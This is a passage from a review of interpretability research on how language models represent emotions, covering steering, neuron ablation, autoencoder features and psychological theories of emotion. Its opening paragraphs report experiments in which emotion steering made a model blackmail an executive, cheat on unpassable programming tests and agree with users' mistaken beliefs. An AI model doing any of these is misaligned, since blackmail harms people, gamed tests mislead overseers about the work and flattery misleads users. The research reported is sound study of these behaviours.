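Other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so making the model's state more negative is not enough to cause it. Blackmail peaked with weak steering toward "angry" and declined as the steering got stronger. Under strong steering, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

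Steering with the same two directions changed how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. The share of attempts in which it exploited the tests rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers moved from steering against "desperate" to steering toward it. The same change for "calm" lowered the share from about 65% to about 10%. In one example of cheating under "desperate" steering, the text shows no desperation. An emotion direction can therefore influence a decision without making the text sound emotional, and checking only the tone would miss this.

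Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs, while steering away from them made its replies harsher. One direction can thus affect several kinds of behavior.

None of these results depends on how many neurons normally write the directions, because steering adds the vector from outside. To count those neurons, researchers would have to calculate each neuron's contribution to the "desperate" score during the blackmail test, then silence the largest contributors and see whether the blackmail rate falls. Outsiders cannot do this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic has not published its weights, but they could run a similar test on Gemma-2-27B, for which Hollowell released code and data.

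### The search for a persistent emotional state

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in the model, like the sadness that usually stays with a person after terrible news even while they read something cheerful. They did not find one. The emotion scores they measured mostly followed the emotion that mattered for the next few words.

In eight conversations where a suitable reply would differ in tone from the user's message, emotion scores at the end of the message barely correlated with scores just before the reply (r = 0.11). Scores just before the reply predicted scores during it (r = 0.87) better than scores at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The model therefore seems to prepare the tone of a reply before its first word. The "loving" score rose just before the reply in all eight conversations, whatever the user had expressed.

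Because these directions came from stories that express an emotion throughout, they might have missed a state that persists in the background. The researchers therefore generated dialogues that begin by giving a character one of 15 emotions, which the character may or may not go on to show. They trained a single probe on all the dialogues and tested it on the 10% they had held back:

| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
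|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The probe's accuracy was above the 6.7% expected from guessing, but the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues rather than a lasting state. When they ran it on ordinary documents, it responded weakly, and the highest-scoring passages had little recognizable emotional content. Its accuracy was lowest on neutral topics, where the text itself contains the fewest clues.

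The failure does not rule out a persistent state. The researchers suggest that the state might be nonlinear, which a linear probe could miss, or that it might exist only in information stored at earlier tokens, which attention heads can retrieve when it becomes relevant. In the second case, the heads would reconstruct the emotion repeatedly, and no set of neurons would have to stay active to maintain it. It is unclear whether this mechanism would satisfy theories that require an emotion to last.

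### Separate directions for two speakers

The two participants in a conversation may feel different emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the human and the AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They found separate directions for each participant's emotion during each participant's turns.

The direction for the present speaker's anger was very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The two directions for the other speaker's anger also resembled each other. But the "present speaker" and "other speaker" directions for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. Within each group, the emotions were arranged in much the same way, with similar emotions close together.

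The same pattern appeared when two generic characters replaced the human and the assistant, so the model does not seem to have a special set of directions for the assistant. The directions also seem to come largely from the model's initial training on text. Later training made the "brooding" and "reflective" directions more active before the assistant's replies, and the "playful" and "enthusiastic" directions less active. These shifts were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (r = 0.90).

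A single emotion word can therefore correspond to at least two directions, and a search for the neurons that write to one could miss neurons that write to the other. Some neurons may write to both, even if the directions are perpendicular. For example, a neuron with the write vector (1, 1) contributes equally to the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### Scoring each neuron as an emotion detector

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, make the most direct claim that emotion is distributed across units. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and several other models, using neutral sentences that a language model had rewritten in different emotional tones. They also checked whether the emotion directions carried over to collections of human-written text in five languages.

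To examine single neurons, the researchers adapted ML-AURA, which others had used to find neurons that respond to toxic text. The method treats each neuron as a detector for one emotion and scores each text by the neuron's highest activation on any token. The researchers then measured how well these scores separate texts with the target emotion from texts with any other emotion.

Reichman and colleagues measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the target emotion scores higher than a random text without it. Suppose a neuron scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two sad texts, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on three texts that aren't sad. The sad text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A neuron that didn't separate the texts at all would get 0.5, and one that separated them perfectly would get 1. They counted a neuron as selective if its AUROC was above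 0.9.

They report these shares for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Emotions or part of the network | Selective neurons |
|---|---|
| Sadness | 98% |
| Surprise | 97% |
| Fear | 48% |
| Average of six basic emotions | 75% |
| Average of envy, excitement and neutral | 88% |
| First layer | 76% |
| Layer 26 (the highest) | 79% |
| Final layer | 76.3% |
| MLP blocks | 79% |
| Attention blocks | 76.5% |

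The share varied between layers with no clear trend. In the other models, too, more than half of the neurons in every layer passed the threshold. The order of the emotions along the main axes of variation was stable across layers, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 for the first axis in the base Llama model. Reichman and colleagues conclude that the network encodes emotion broadly and redundantly, and they compare this with theories that human emotions arise from general-purpose brain processes.

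It is hard to see how so many neurons could have passed the test as they describe it. A neuron gives each text a single score, so it ranks all the texts in one order, and only a few emotions can be near the top. Suppose that the nine categories are equally common and that a neuron ranks sad and surprised texts, thoroughly mixed, above everything else. A sad text then beats texts from seven categories every time and surprised texts half the time, so the AUROC for sadness is

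(7 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.94

The AUROC for surprise is the same, so the neuron passes for both. If three categories share the top, the figure for each is

(6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.875

This is below the threshold, and no other ranking can get three categories above it. A neuron could be selective for at most two of the nine categories, so the average share of selective neurons could not exceed 2/9, or 22%. The reported average over the nine categories is about 79%. Also counting neurons that are reliably less active on the target emotion would only double the limit, to 44%.

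The limit would be higher if some categories were far more common than others, or if the comparison texts were not the other eight categories. For example, if the researchers compared each emotion with unemotional text, a neuron that responded to any emotional writing could be counted for every emotion. The percentages would then show that many neurons respond to emotional writing, but not that most distinguish sadness from fear.

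Scoring each neuron by its highest activation on any token may also inflate the number of neurons that seem to detect a given emotion, because longer texts give a neuron more chances to reach a high value. If a neuron is strongly active on a random 5% of tokens, it will be strongly active at least once in 40% of ten-token texts and 79% of thirty-token texts. If the sad versions of the sentences were longer than the rest, many neurons unrelated to sadness would score higher on them.

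Even if the percentages are right, they don't show that the model needs all these neurons. A single neuron in an early layer might add a sadness vector to the residual stream. Thousands of later neurons read from the stream, and any whose input weights overlap slightly with that vector would be a little more or less active on sad text. Many could pass a selectivity test. Yet silencing any one of them might have no effect, even though silencing the first neuron would remove the signal from them all.

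This example cannot explain the high share in the first layer, which has no earlier neurons to read from. Neurons there can pick up information about emotion directly from the input words. The researchers did not silence any neurons to test which ones matter.

Reichman and colleagues trained a small network to shift the residual stream within a 40-dimensional emotion space at selected layers, so that the model would give a text a chosen emotion label. On English text, the share of answers with the target label rose from 9% to 83% in Llama-3.1-8B. Like the Claude experiments, this shows that the model uses emotional information in the stream, but not how many neurons put it there.

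### Splitting an emotion into features

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to break an emotion direction into parts. It is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's residual stream from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, d₁ is the fixed direction of the first feature, and f₁ is how active that feature is on the current token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. An emotion direction found by averaging may combine several features.

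Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, looked for the features behind 26 emotions in a Gemma and a Llama model. For each emotion, they took the emotion word and up to ten words that people associate with it, then collected every feature that was active on any of them. For "fear" in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, this gave 986 features. The sets for all 26 emotions together included 8,249 of the roughly 16,000 available features.

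A set that includes half of all features must contain many that have little to do with emotion, such as features for parts of speech. If fear is typical, each feature belongs to about three emotions on average. Wu and colleagues therefore used a mathematical method to pick out the features most specific to fear, which left 45. They combined these into a steering vector, built vectors for five other emotions in the same way, and had both models write sentences around neutral words such as "conduct". As the steering became stronger, a separate classifier rated the sentences as expressing more of the intended emotion.

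Steering a few dozen features in one layer can be enough to make a model's text sound fearful, though the model may not use the same features when it isn't steered.

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* chose features by their effect on the model's answer. It studied seven models on 9,870 texts in which people had labeled their own emotions. The researchers silenced one feature at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct emotion label changed. They kept the features that mostly affected one emotion, then silenced the strongest ones together, adding more until the combined effect leveled off. The table gives averages over the seven models, some of which they tested with two autoencoders:

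| Emotion | Features, all layers together | Average effect of one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.04 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.10 |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.56 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.38 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.28 |

Fear and surprise depend on fewer, stronger features, while disgust depends on about twice as many weaker ones. Some emotions may therefore be more distributed than others within the same model.

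The absolute numbers are less informative because they depend on the autoencoder, the tool that divides the model's activity into features. When only the autoencoder's setting for how many features can be active at once was different, the total for all six emotions fell from 313 features to 134 in one version of Gemma-3-4B, and from 518 to 161 in a version of Gemma-3-12B.

The totals also count some information more than once. The residual stream carries information forward, and each layer has a separate autoencoder, so the same information may appear as a new feature in the next layer. In a test that supports this, the researchers silenced the fear features in one layer, then reset the fear features in the next selected layer to their normal values. This recovered 73% to 105% of the lost score for "fear". For disgust, the test recovered 51% to 75%.

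Having few features for an emotion did not always make a model more dependent on them. Silencing an emotion's features in a single layer changed the most correct answers for fear and the fewest for disgust. Surprise has almost as few features as fear, but silencing them changed the second-fewest answers. In Gemma-2-9B, silencing the earliest emotion features changed fewer than 20% of correct answers, compared with around 80% in the final layers. Some of the late features may prepare the model to print the word "fear" rather than help it recognize the emotion.

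When the researchers copied disgust features from one text into another, the model often answered "anger". This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found when they silenced disgust neurons in Llama. Amplifying the disgust features still raised the average score for recognizing disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6 out of 1 and left the scores for most other emotions unchanged. Amplifying the surprise features worsened recognition of nearly all the emotions.

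A feature also differs from a neuron or an attention head because the autoencoder calculates each feature's activity from the whole residual stream, to which thousands of units contribute. Thirty-four fear features could therefore depend on 34 neurons or on most of the network. Researchers could find out by replacing v with each feature's direction in the formula for a neuron's contribution.

An emotion may have many features because the model stores the same signal repeatedly or because the emotion has several varieties. The researchers grouped the features by the texts on which they were active and read the strongest examples. In some models, disgust divided into a reaction to contamination or the body and a reaction to people who violate social norms. Joy divided into pleasure in company or experiences and pleasure in achievements or rewards. Sadness was harder to divide because most of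 its groups centered on loss. Averaging all disgust texts to find a direction would mix the two kinds of disgust, and a model may use different neurons for disgust at spoiled food than for disgust at a betrayal.

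## Why do the two kinds of study disagree?

Studies that silence units and studies that steer along directions seldom change the same thing or measure the same outcome. These are the main experiments:

| Study | Model | Task | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B | Replying in a requested emotion | Top-ranked neurons and heads | Emotion score; tone of the text only after amplifying |
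| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | Continuing a story from an image | Attention heads | Emotional alignment, for anger |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B | Labeling dialogues | Low-entropy neurons | Label accuracy |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Labeling conversations | 1% or 10% of neurons | Label accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three audio-language models | Labeling speech | 0.5% of neurons | Accuracy for the target emotion and for others |
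| Tak and colleagues | Ten models | Labeling described events | Whole blocks in neighboring layers | Changed or lost answers |
| *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* | Seven models | Labeling texts | Autoencoder features | Changed labels |
| Reichman and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and others | Reading emotional sentences | No single neurons | Share of neurons that separate emotions |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Choices, a blackmail test, programming | Emotion directions | Behavior |

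None of these experiments silences neurons or heads and then checks whether the model's writing loses its emotional tone. None of them both removes an emotion direction from a model and, separately, silences the units that write that direction. Their results can therefore differ without contradicting each other.

### Removing a direction and silencing its writers

A direction that matters to a model can have a handful of writers or thousands, so evidence that it matters leaves their number open. Removing a direction and silencing a neuron also take different things away. Take neuron A from the toy example, with write vector w = (2, 1) and happiness direction v = (0.6, 0.8). To remove the direction from this neuron's output, researchers would replace w with

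w − (w · v)v = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The neuron is as active as before and still writes to the residual stream, but it adds nothing to the happiness score. Silencing it would also remove the (0.8, −0.6) part, which may be used for grammar or topic. Removing the direction everywhere would instead change the output of every unit that writes along v, even when that output is unrelated to happiness.

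*The Pain Axis* (2026) applied this kind of edit to 25 models. It removed directions for pain, fear and negative emotion from the token vectors, attention outputs and MLP outputs, which together are everything that writes to the stream. In 24 of the models, replies to distressing scenarios stayed essentially the same. Although the edit was this thorough, the result is weak evidence against the directions because the models had shown no distress to begin with. They mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no human feelings, so the edit had little to remove.

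A model may also have more than one direction for what seems like a single concept. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) looked for empathy directions in three models, once as they read text and once as they wrote replies. The reading and writing directions had cosine similarities of only 0.13 to 0.20. Removing a direction at every layer changed a judge's score for cognitive empathy by at most 0.20 points in eight of nine tests. In the ninth, removing a reading direction from Gemma-2-9B lowered the score by 0.53.

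These samples were small, and empathy is not an emotion in the way anger is. If emotions behave the same way, though, the neurons that matter for labeling anger and those that matter for writing angrily may contribute to different directions. Most of the neuron studies tested labeling, while Wang and colleagues tested expression.

### What a steep early drop shows

Wang and colleagues inferred that a few neurons dominate because the emotion score fell steeply as they silenced the first ones and then leveled off in Llama. A curve of this shape can arise even when most of the score comes from many small contributors. A better measure is the participation ratio, which turns a list of contributions c into an effective number of units:

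participation ratio = (sum of c)² / (sum of c²)

If 50 neurons contribute equally, the ratio is 50. If one neuron does everything, it is 1. Here are two networks whose contributions both add up to 100:

| Contributions | Share from the top two | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and eighty 1s | 20% | 10,000 / 280 ≈ 36 |
| 40, 40 and twenty 1s | 80% | 10,000 / 3,220 ≈ 3 |

In both networks, silencing the neurons in order of size produces two large drops in the score, then a drop of one point per neuron. After ten neurons, the score has fallen by 28 points in one network and 88 in the other. The difference is clear only because we know that both scores started at 100. If a score had started at 30, a fall of 28 points would be nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues' results do not include the starting scores.

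Their figures for anger in Qwen, which go up to 512 silenced neurons per layer, allow a rough estimate. If the neurons added at each step contributed equally, the participation ratio for those 512 would be about 56. Unequal contributions within a step would make the ratio lower, but including the layer's other 18,432 neurons could raise it. The estimate also treats the effects of ablation as direct contributions, which is only approximately correct.

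Fifty-six neurons are about 0.3% of a layer, which is far from an even spread. But 56 in each of 28 layers adds up to nearly 1,600 neurons, and that is hard to call a few. The result could reasonably be called either "localized" or "distributed", so part of the dispute is about which word to use.

The participation ratio works only for contributions with the same sign. Two neurons that contribute 50 and −49 have a ratio of 1/4,901, which is meaningless, so researchers would have to calculate it separately for neurons that raise a score and neurons that lower it. They also can't calculate it from the percentages that Reichman and colleagues report, because those show how many neurons respond to an emotion, not how much each one contributes.

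Scores may also level off because the selected attention heads supply overlapping information. In *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (2026), emotion-recognition scores rose quickly with the first few selected heads, leveled off, and then fell as the researchers included more. The selected heads attended to emotion words more than other heads did. Heads that attend to the same words would supply much the same information, so the first few could be enough even if many others carried it too. Researchers drew the wrong conclusion from the sentiment neuron for the same reason.

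### Self-repair after damage

Suppose an attention head raises the model's score for the correct next word by 0.5, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's preferred answer.

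Removing an attention layer that supported the answer often led a later attention layer to increase its own support. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less when that answer had lost support. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost support. At that rate, a component that normally contributed 10 points would appear to contribute only 3.

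*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same thing for single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair needs no backup mechanism at all. Before a model scores possible next words, it divides the final residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, which magnifies everything left in it. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, then

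change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the correct word had a score of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, rather than −0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they consider the figure a rough guide.

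Lee and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both suggested that compensation explains why silencing supposed emotion neurons did little harm or even raised accuracy. The final division can't be the reason, because it scales every label's score by the same factor and so doesn't change their order. Other kinds of repair could explain the result, and so could the method of silencing. Rushing and Nanda warn that setting an output to zero can push a model into states that no real input would produce, and they recommend gentler replacements, such as activations from other text.

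No emotion study in the table measured how later layers responded to the damage, so self-repair remains a conjecture in those studies. The two studies that established self-repair removed one head or one layer at a time and looked at next-word prediction. Neither silenced neurons in many layers at once, which could also damage the components that compensate for the loss.

Self-repair mainly weakens the inference from "silencing these neurons changed nothing" to "emotion is distributed". Suppose either of two heads can supply an anger signal. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both eliminates the signal. Testing heads one at a time would therefore suggest that the signal depends on no particular head, when it depends on just two. Whether the head that normally supplies the signal is "necessary" is then partly a matter of definition, since the intact model uses it but can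 produce the signal without it.

### Neurons as one way to divide up activity

A network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Interpretability researchers think models do this through superposition, in which a combination of neurons represents each concept and each neuron belongs to many combinations.

Four neurons, A, B, C and D, can be paired in six ways, so they can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. Anger might activate A and B, while hospitals activate A and C. A later layer can detect anger by adding the activations of A and B. The total is 2 for anger, 1 for the four concepts that share one neuron with it, and 0 for the concept that uses C and D. A threshold of 1.5 always identifies anger if the concepts occur one at a time.

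Three experiments on the four neurons in this network would support three different conclusions. Each neuron is equally active for three concepts, so a search for neurons selective for anger would find none. A search for neurons that contribute to the anger direction would find two. Silencing A would halve the anger total and take it below the threshold, but it would damage the representations of hospitals and one other concept just as badly.

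Superposition can make a network detect a concept that is absent. If a text activates the pair A and C together with the pair B and D, all four neurons are active and the network wrongly detects anger. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where small networks stored more concepts than they had dimensions when each concept occurred rarely.

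Interference of this kind may help explain a result from research on speech. Zhao and colleagues got consistent gains when they amplified the neurons for one chosen emotion, but weaker and less reliable gains when they amplified the neurons for all the emotions together. They attribute the difference to interference between the emotions. Competition between the answer labels could also produce it, so this evidence is only suggestive.

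The number of units involved depends on which kind of unit is counted. If four neurons each contribute 25 points to an anger score, the participation ratio is 4. If a sparse autoencoder represents the joint activity of those neurons as one feature contributing 100 points, the ratio is 1, even though the model is the same.

### Where a function lies and where intervention works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that knowing where a model seems to store a fact was little help in choosing which layer to edit, though many researchers had assumed it would be. The researchers used a patching method to find the layers that seemed to hold a fact, then rewrote the fact by changing the weights of one layer at a time. The strength of the patching result at a layer was almost unrelated to how well editing that layer worked. In one variant of the editing task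 the two were related, but the choice of layer alone still predicted success much better than the patching result did.

One explanation is that an edit can override information at any layer it passes through. If layer 5 produces an emotion signal and layer 20 uses it, researchers can change the outcome by editing layer 12, which does neither. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about how a model normally produces emotion, whether researchers steer with a broad direction or with selected neurons. Patching can still identify the layers that the intact model relies on, even if a different layer is easier to edit.

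*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) compares a direction with a set of neurons in one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model first labeled the emotion in photographs of everyday scenes as fear, happiness, sadness or neutral. Four selection methods together picked out 256 fear neurons. Silencing them cut the share of frightening images that the model labeled correctly by 12.9 percentage points and barely affected the other labels. Silencing random neurons, including sets matched by layer and activation size, had almost no effect on average.

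Zhou also found a fear direction by subtracting the model's average activity on neutral images from its average on frightening ones. Adding half of this difference in layers 22 to 24 raised the share of test images labeled as fear by 45.7 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for a random direction. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the same intervention raised the share by only 7.5 points on the images Zhou used to choose how much of the difference to add.

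Zhou then applied both interventions to a different task, in which the model examined photographs of 65 earthquake-damaged buildings and judged whether each was safe to enter. Of these buildings, 37 were unsafe:

| Intervention | Unsafe buildings that the model flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Adding the fear direction | 28 |
| Subtracting the fear direction | 0 |
| Adding a random direction | 12 |
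| Doubling the fear neurons' activations | 11 |
| Silencing the fear neurons | 11 |

Adding the fear direction also made the model flag 10 of the 28 other buildings, up from none. The model became more likely to call a building unsafe but no better at identifying the unsafe ones.

Zhou concludes that neurons can be necessary for the task used to find them but still be the wrong thing to manipulate in another. The experiment supports this as practical advice, but it compared the neurons and the direction unevenly. Doubling a neuron's activation does little if it is almost inactive, as fear neurons may be on pictures of buildings. Adding the direction contributed a fixed amount of fear-related activity whatever the picture showed. Also, only 51 of the 256 neurons were in the layers where Zhou added the direction. A closer comparison would raise the neurons to the levels they reach on frightening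 images, much as Wang and colleagues did for requested emotions.

Zhou also subtracted a fixed amount of the fear direction instead of removing it. This can push the fear score below its usual value for neutral images, so the zero in the table doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction when it judges buildings.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether emotional expression depends on a few units, researchers would need to turn off the neurons and attention heads that contribute most to an emotion direction and, in a separate test on the same model, remove the direction itself. They would then have to score the model's text, its recognition of emotions and its unrelated abilities. None of the studies described so far has done all of this, but several have done parts of it.

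*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) removed a valence direction from one attention layer's output, and also silenced that layer's heads, while a model made choices involving pain and pleasure. Removing the direction changed nothing. Silencing all 16 heads lowered the model's preference for one option over another by 0.063, and silencing one particular head raised it by 0.063. The paper describes the effect as distributed across heads, but every nonzero ablation result has this same size, 1/16 after rounding, which may be the smallest step the model's number format could record.

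Work on directions alone has made more progress with generated text. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), models write stories about a happy, sad, angry or frightened character while the researchers remove the direction for that emotion. They also test the models on stories about the other three emotions and on 50 unrelated instructions, to see what else the removal disturbs. These tests are needed because, in a preliminary check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing the anger direction in the standard way changed the model's most likely next token at 11% of positions in stories about other emotions, compared with 17% in angry stories.

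The controls need as much care as the interventions. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed a seven-dimensional space of emotion directions from one layer of two small Qwen models. Accuracy at telling positive tweets from negative ones fell by 9.3 and 9.7 points, compared with less than one point when they removed seven random dimensions. This comparison is not decisive, because the two removals took away different amounts of activity. In the smaller model, which has 896 dimensions, the emotion space held 4.66% of the activity, measured by squared length, while seven random dimensions held 0.77%.

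Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the test, removing only enough of the emotion space to match the random removal. The extra loss from removing emotion shrank to 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger one. On sentences from movie reviews, it was below 0.7 points in both and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the matching was strict. Because squared length grows with the square of the fraction removed, the researchers must have removed only about two-fifths of the emotion component in the smaller model and one-fifth in the larger. A random direction is also a weak control. Comparing emotion with other things the model represents, such as topic or formality, would be a harder test.

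It also helps to confirm that a control intervention changed the model's output. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction linked to replies that go off the rails, and the number of such replies fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction left the counts almost unchanged, at 19 and 23, even though it altered the wording of more than 40 of the 50 replies each time.

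An experiment that combined these methods could settle the disagreement. Llama-3.2-3B would be a good model to test because it replies angrily to nearly every prompt when told to, so a loss of anger would be easy to detect. Researchers would find the anger direction using one set of prompts. They would then rank neurons and heads by how much more they contribute to it under the anger instruction than under other emotion instructions, which would exclude units that are always active.

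On new prompts, they would silence the top 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units by giving them the activations they have under the other instructions. In a separate run, they would remove the direction at the same layers and token positions. Each intervention would need random controls matched for layer and for the amount of activity removed. Judges who did not know the condition would rate the tone and fluency of the replies, and the model would also label emotions and answer questions on unrelated subjects. If the model stayed fluent and kept its other abilities, the results would be fairly easy to interpret:

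| Silencing a few top writers | Removing the direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anger disappears | Anger disappears | A few units write a direction that the model needs |
| Anger survives until thousands of units are silent | Anger disappears | The model needs the direction, which has many writers |
| Anger disappears | Anger survives | The units work through something other than this direction |
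| Anger survives | Anger survives | Another direction carries the tone, or the network compensates |

Researchers could also check for self-repair by recording what each later layer adds to the anger score before and after the damage. To test whether a few units are sufficient in the stricter sense, they could remove the anger direction from the output of every unit except the top writers. If the replies were still angry, those writers would be enough to supply the signal along that direction, with the rest of the network otherwise working as usual.

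## What must be global, according to architectural theories of emotion?

Whether an anger direction works like an emotion depends on what emotions do, so counting the units that write the direction would not show this. Several psychologists and computer scientists have explained what emotions do through theories of the mind's architecture, meaning its parts and how they pass information and control to one another. In all of these theories, an emotion affects much of the system at once. But the theorists mostly leave open how many parts it takes to produce that effect, and some describe a single, simple mechanism.

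### Interrupts and alarms

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, asked how a mind that does only a few things at a time can survive with many needs in an unpredictable world. He described thinking as a program with a hierarchy of goals. "Walk to the 1400 block" calls on "walk the length of a block", which calls on "step with left foot", so every step serves the top goal. A new need can wait in a queue until the current program ends. This works if the need arises long before it becomes critical, but not if it is as urgent as avoiding an oncoming car.

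A mind with such deadlines needs an interrupt system, and Simon set two requirements for it. First, some processing must run almost continuously to detect urgent conditions, either alongside the main program or by rapidly alternating with it. Second, this processing must be able to interrupt the main program, so that new goals replace the old ones. The system may later resume the old program or abandon it. Simon identified emotion with this mechanism and named three kinds of trigger: sudden events, bodily needs, and memories or associations that arouse anxiety.

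Simon described hunger and thirst as drives that grow with the hours since the last meal or drink and interrupt the main program when they cross a threshold. If thirst grows by 10 points an hour and hunger by 4, and both thresholds are 40, thirst will interrupt after four hours and hunger after ten. Comparing two numbers is enough to redirect all of the system's behavior because the system has only one main program.

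In Simon's theory, interruption causes bodily arousal rather than resulting from it. He cited evidence that animals still display emotion normally after substantial damage to the connections between the central nervous system and the autonomic nerves, which control functions such as heart rate. He also thought interruption usually helps. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft begins a long, organized response, and behavior becomes disorganized only if the noise keeps interrupting that response too. People need fewer interruptions with practice. An experienced cyclist, for example, can hold a conversation while watching the road, whereas a beginner has to keep breaking it off. The theory has trouble explaining emotions that interrupt nothing, and Simon conceded that it probably does not explain the intense feelings people have when listening to music.

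Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, described a mind with three layers, in which much more happens at once. A reactive layer responds directly to what it detects, a deliberative layer considers what would happen if the system took different actions, and a "meta-management" layer monitors and partly controls the system's own thinking. Each layer has its own forms of perception and action. Because all of this runs concurrently, stopping one program would not stop the rest. Sloman therefore added an alarm mechanism that can receive inputs from, and send control signals to, many parts of the system. It matches patterns instead of reasoning, which makes it fast but "stupid". It makes mistakes, though training can improve it.

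An attention filter partly protects the deliberative layer from interruption. It blocks weak distractions, and its threshold can rise during urgent and intricate work. An alarm or a very intense perception may still get through. Sloman argues that a cruder mechanism has to overrule the more intelligent parts of the system only because those parts are slow and often lack information.

He distinguishes three classes of emotion by the layers they need. Primary emotions, such as being startled, need only the reactive layer and an alarm. Secondary emotions, such as apprehension and relief, also need the ability to think about what might happen. Tertiary emotions, such as humiliation and infatuation, involve a partial loss of control over one's own attention, so only a system that can control its attention can have them. Grief, for example, can recapture a person's attention for months. Beaudoin,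 Pudło and Hyniewska, in *Mental Perturbance*, connect this loss of control with worry, rumination and other repetitive thought, which they consider a key feature of emotional episodes.

Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz (2005), in *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, recommend this scheme as a general framework for describing minds and robots, in which concepts of emotion refer to the components of an architecture. This sets a high standard of evidence. Sloman calls a model shallow if it only has a variable named "angry" that certain conditions switch on and that triggers certain behavior. He also points out that outward behavior can't reveal the architecture, because infinitely many architectures could produce it.

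### Modes and settings

An interrupt changes what a system is doing, but other theorists have put more weight on how the system works while an emotion lasts. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) built on Simon's theory but started from a mind made of many modules, each with its own goal and running largely independently. These modules can interfere with each other, for example when two are each waiting for the other's output.

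In their theory, the modules communicate in two ways. Some signals have an internal structure that carries meaning, like a sentence or a command to run a particular procedure. Emotion signals are simpler and, the two psychologists propose, older in evolution. They have no meaning within the system and act purely as causes, like hormones. An emotion signal spreads throughout the system, activates some modules and switches others off. The result is one of a small number of modes, which the signal also maintains. Oatley and Johnson-Laird propose at least five, each of which arises when something happens to a plan:

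| Mode | What has happened | What the mode favors |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Steps toward the goal are succeeding | Continuing, with changes where necessary |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed, or a goal is lost | Doing nothing, or looking for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stopping to watch for danger, or escaping |
| Anger | Something is blocking the current plan | Trying harder, or attacking |
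| Disgust | Something violates a goal to do with taste | Rejecting it, or withdrawing |

A mode makes a few goals and actions more available without forcing any one of them. A frightened mammal, for example, may freeze, flee or fight. An insect's fixed responses differ in that a particular cue triggers a particular action.

Because the signal has no meaning, a person in an emotion mode may not know why they are in it, or even that they are in one. Oatley and Johnson-Laird give the example of a speaker who leans forward and talks loudly but feels angry only when somebody asks what is wrong. In adults, a full emotion usually also includes a conscious judgment of what has happened.

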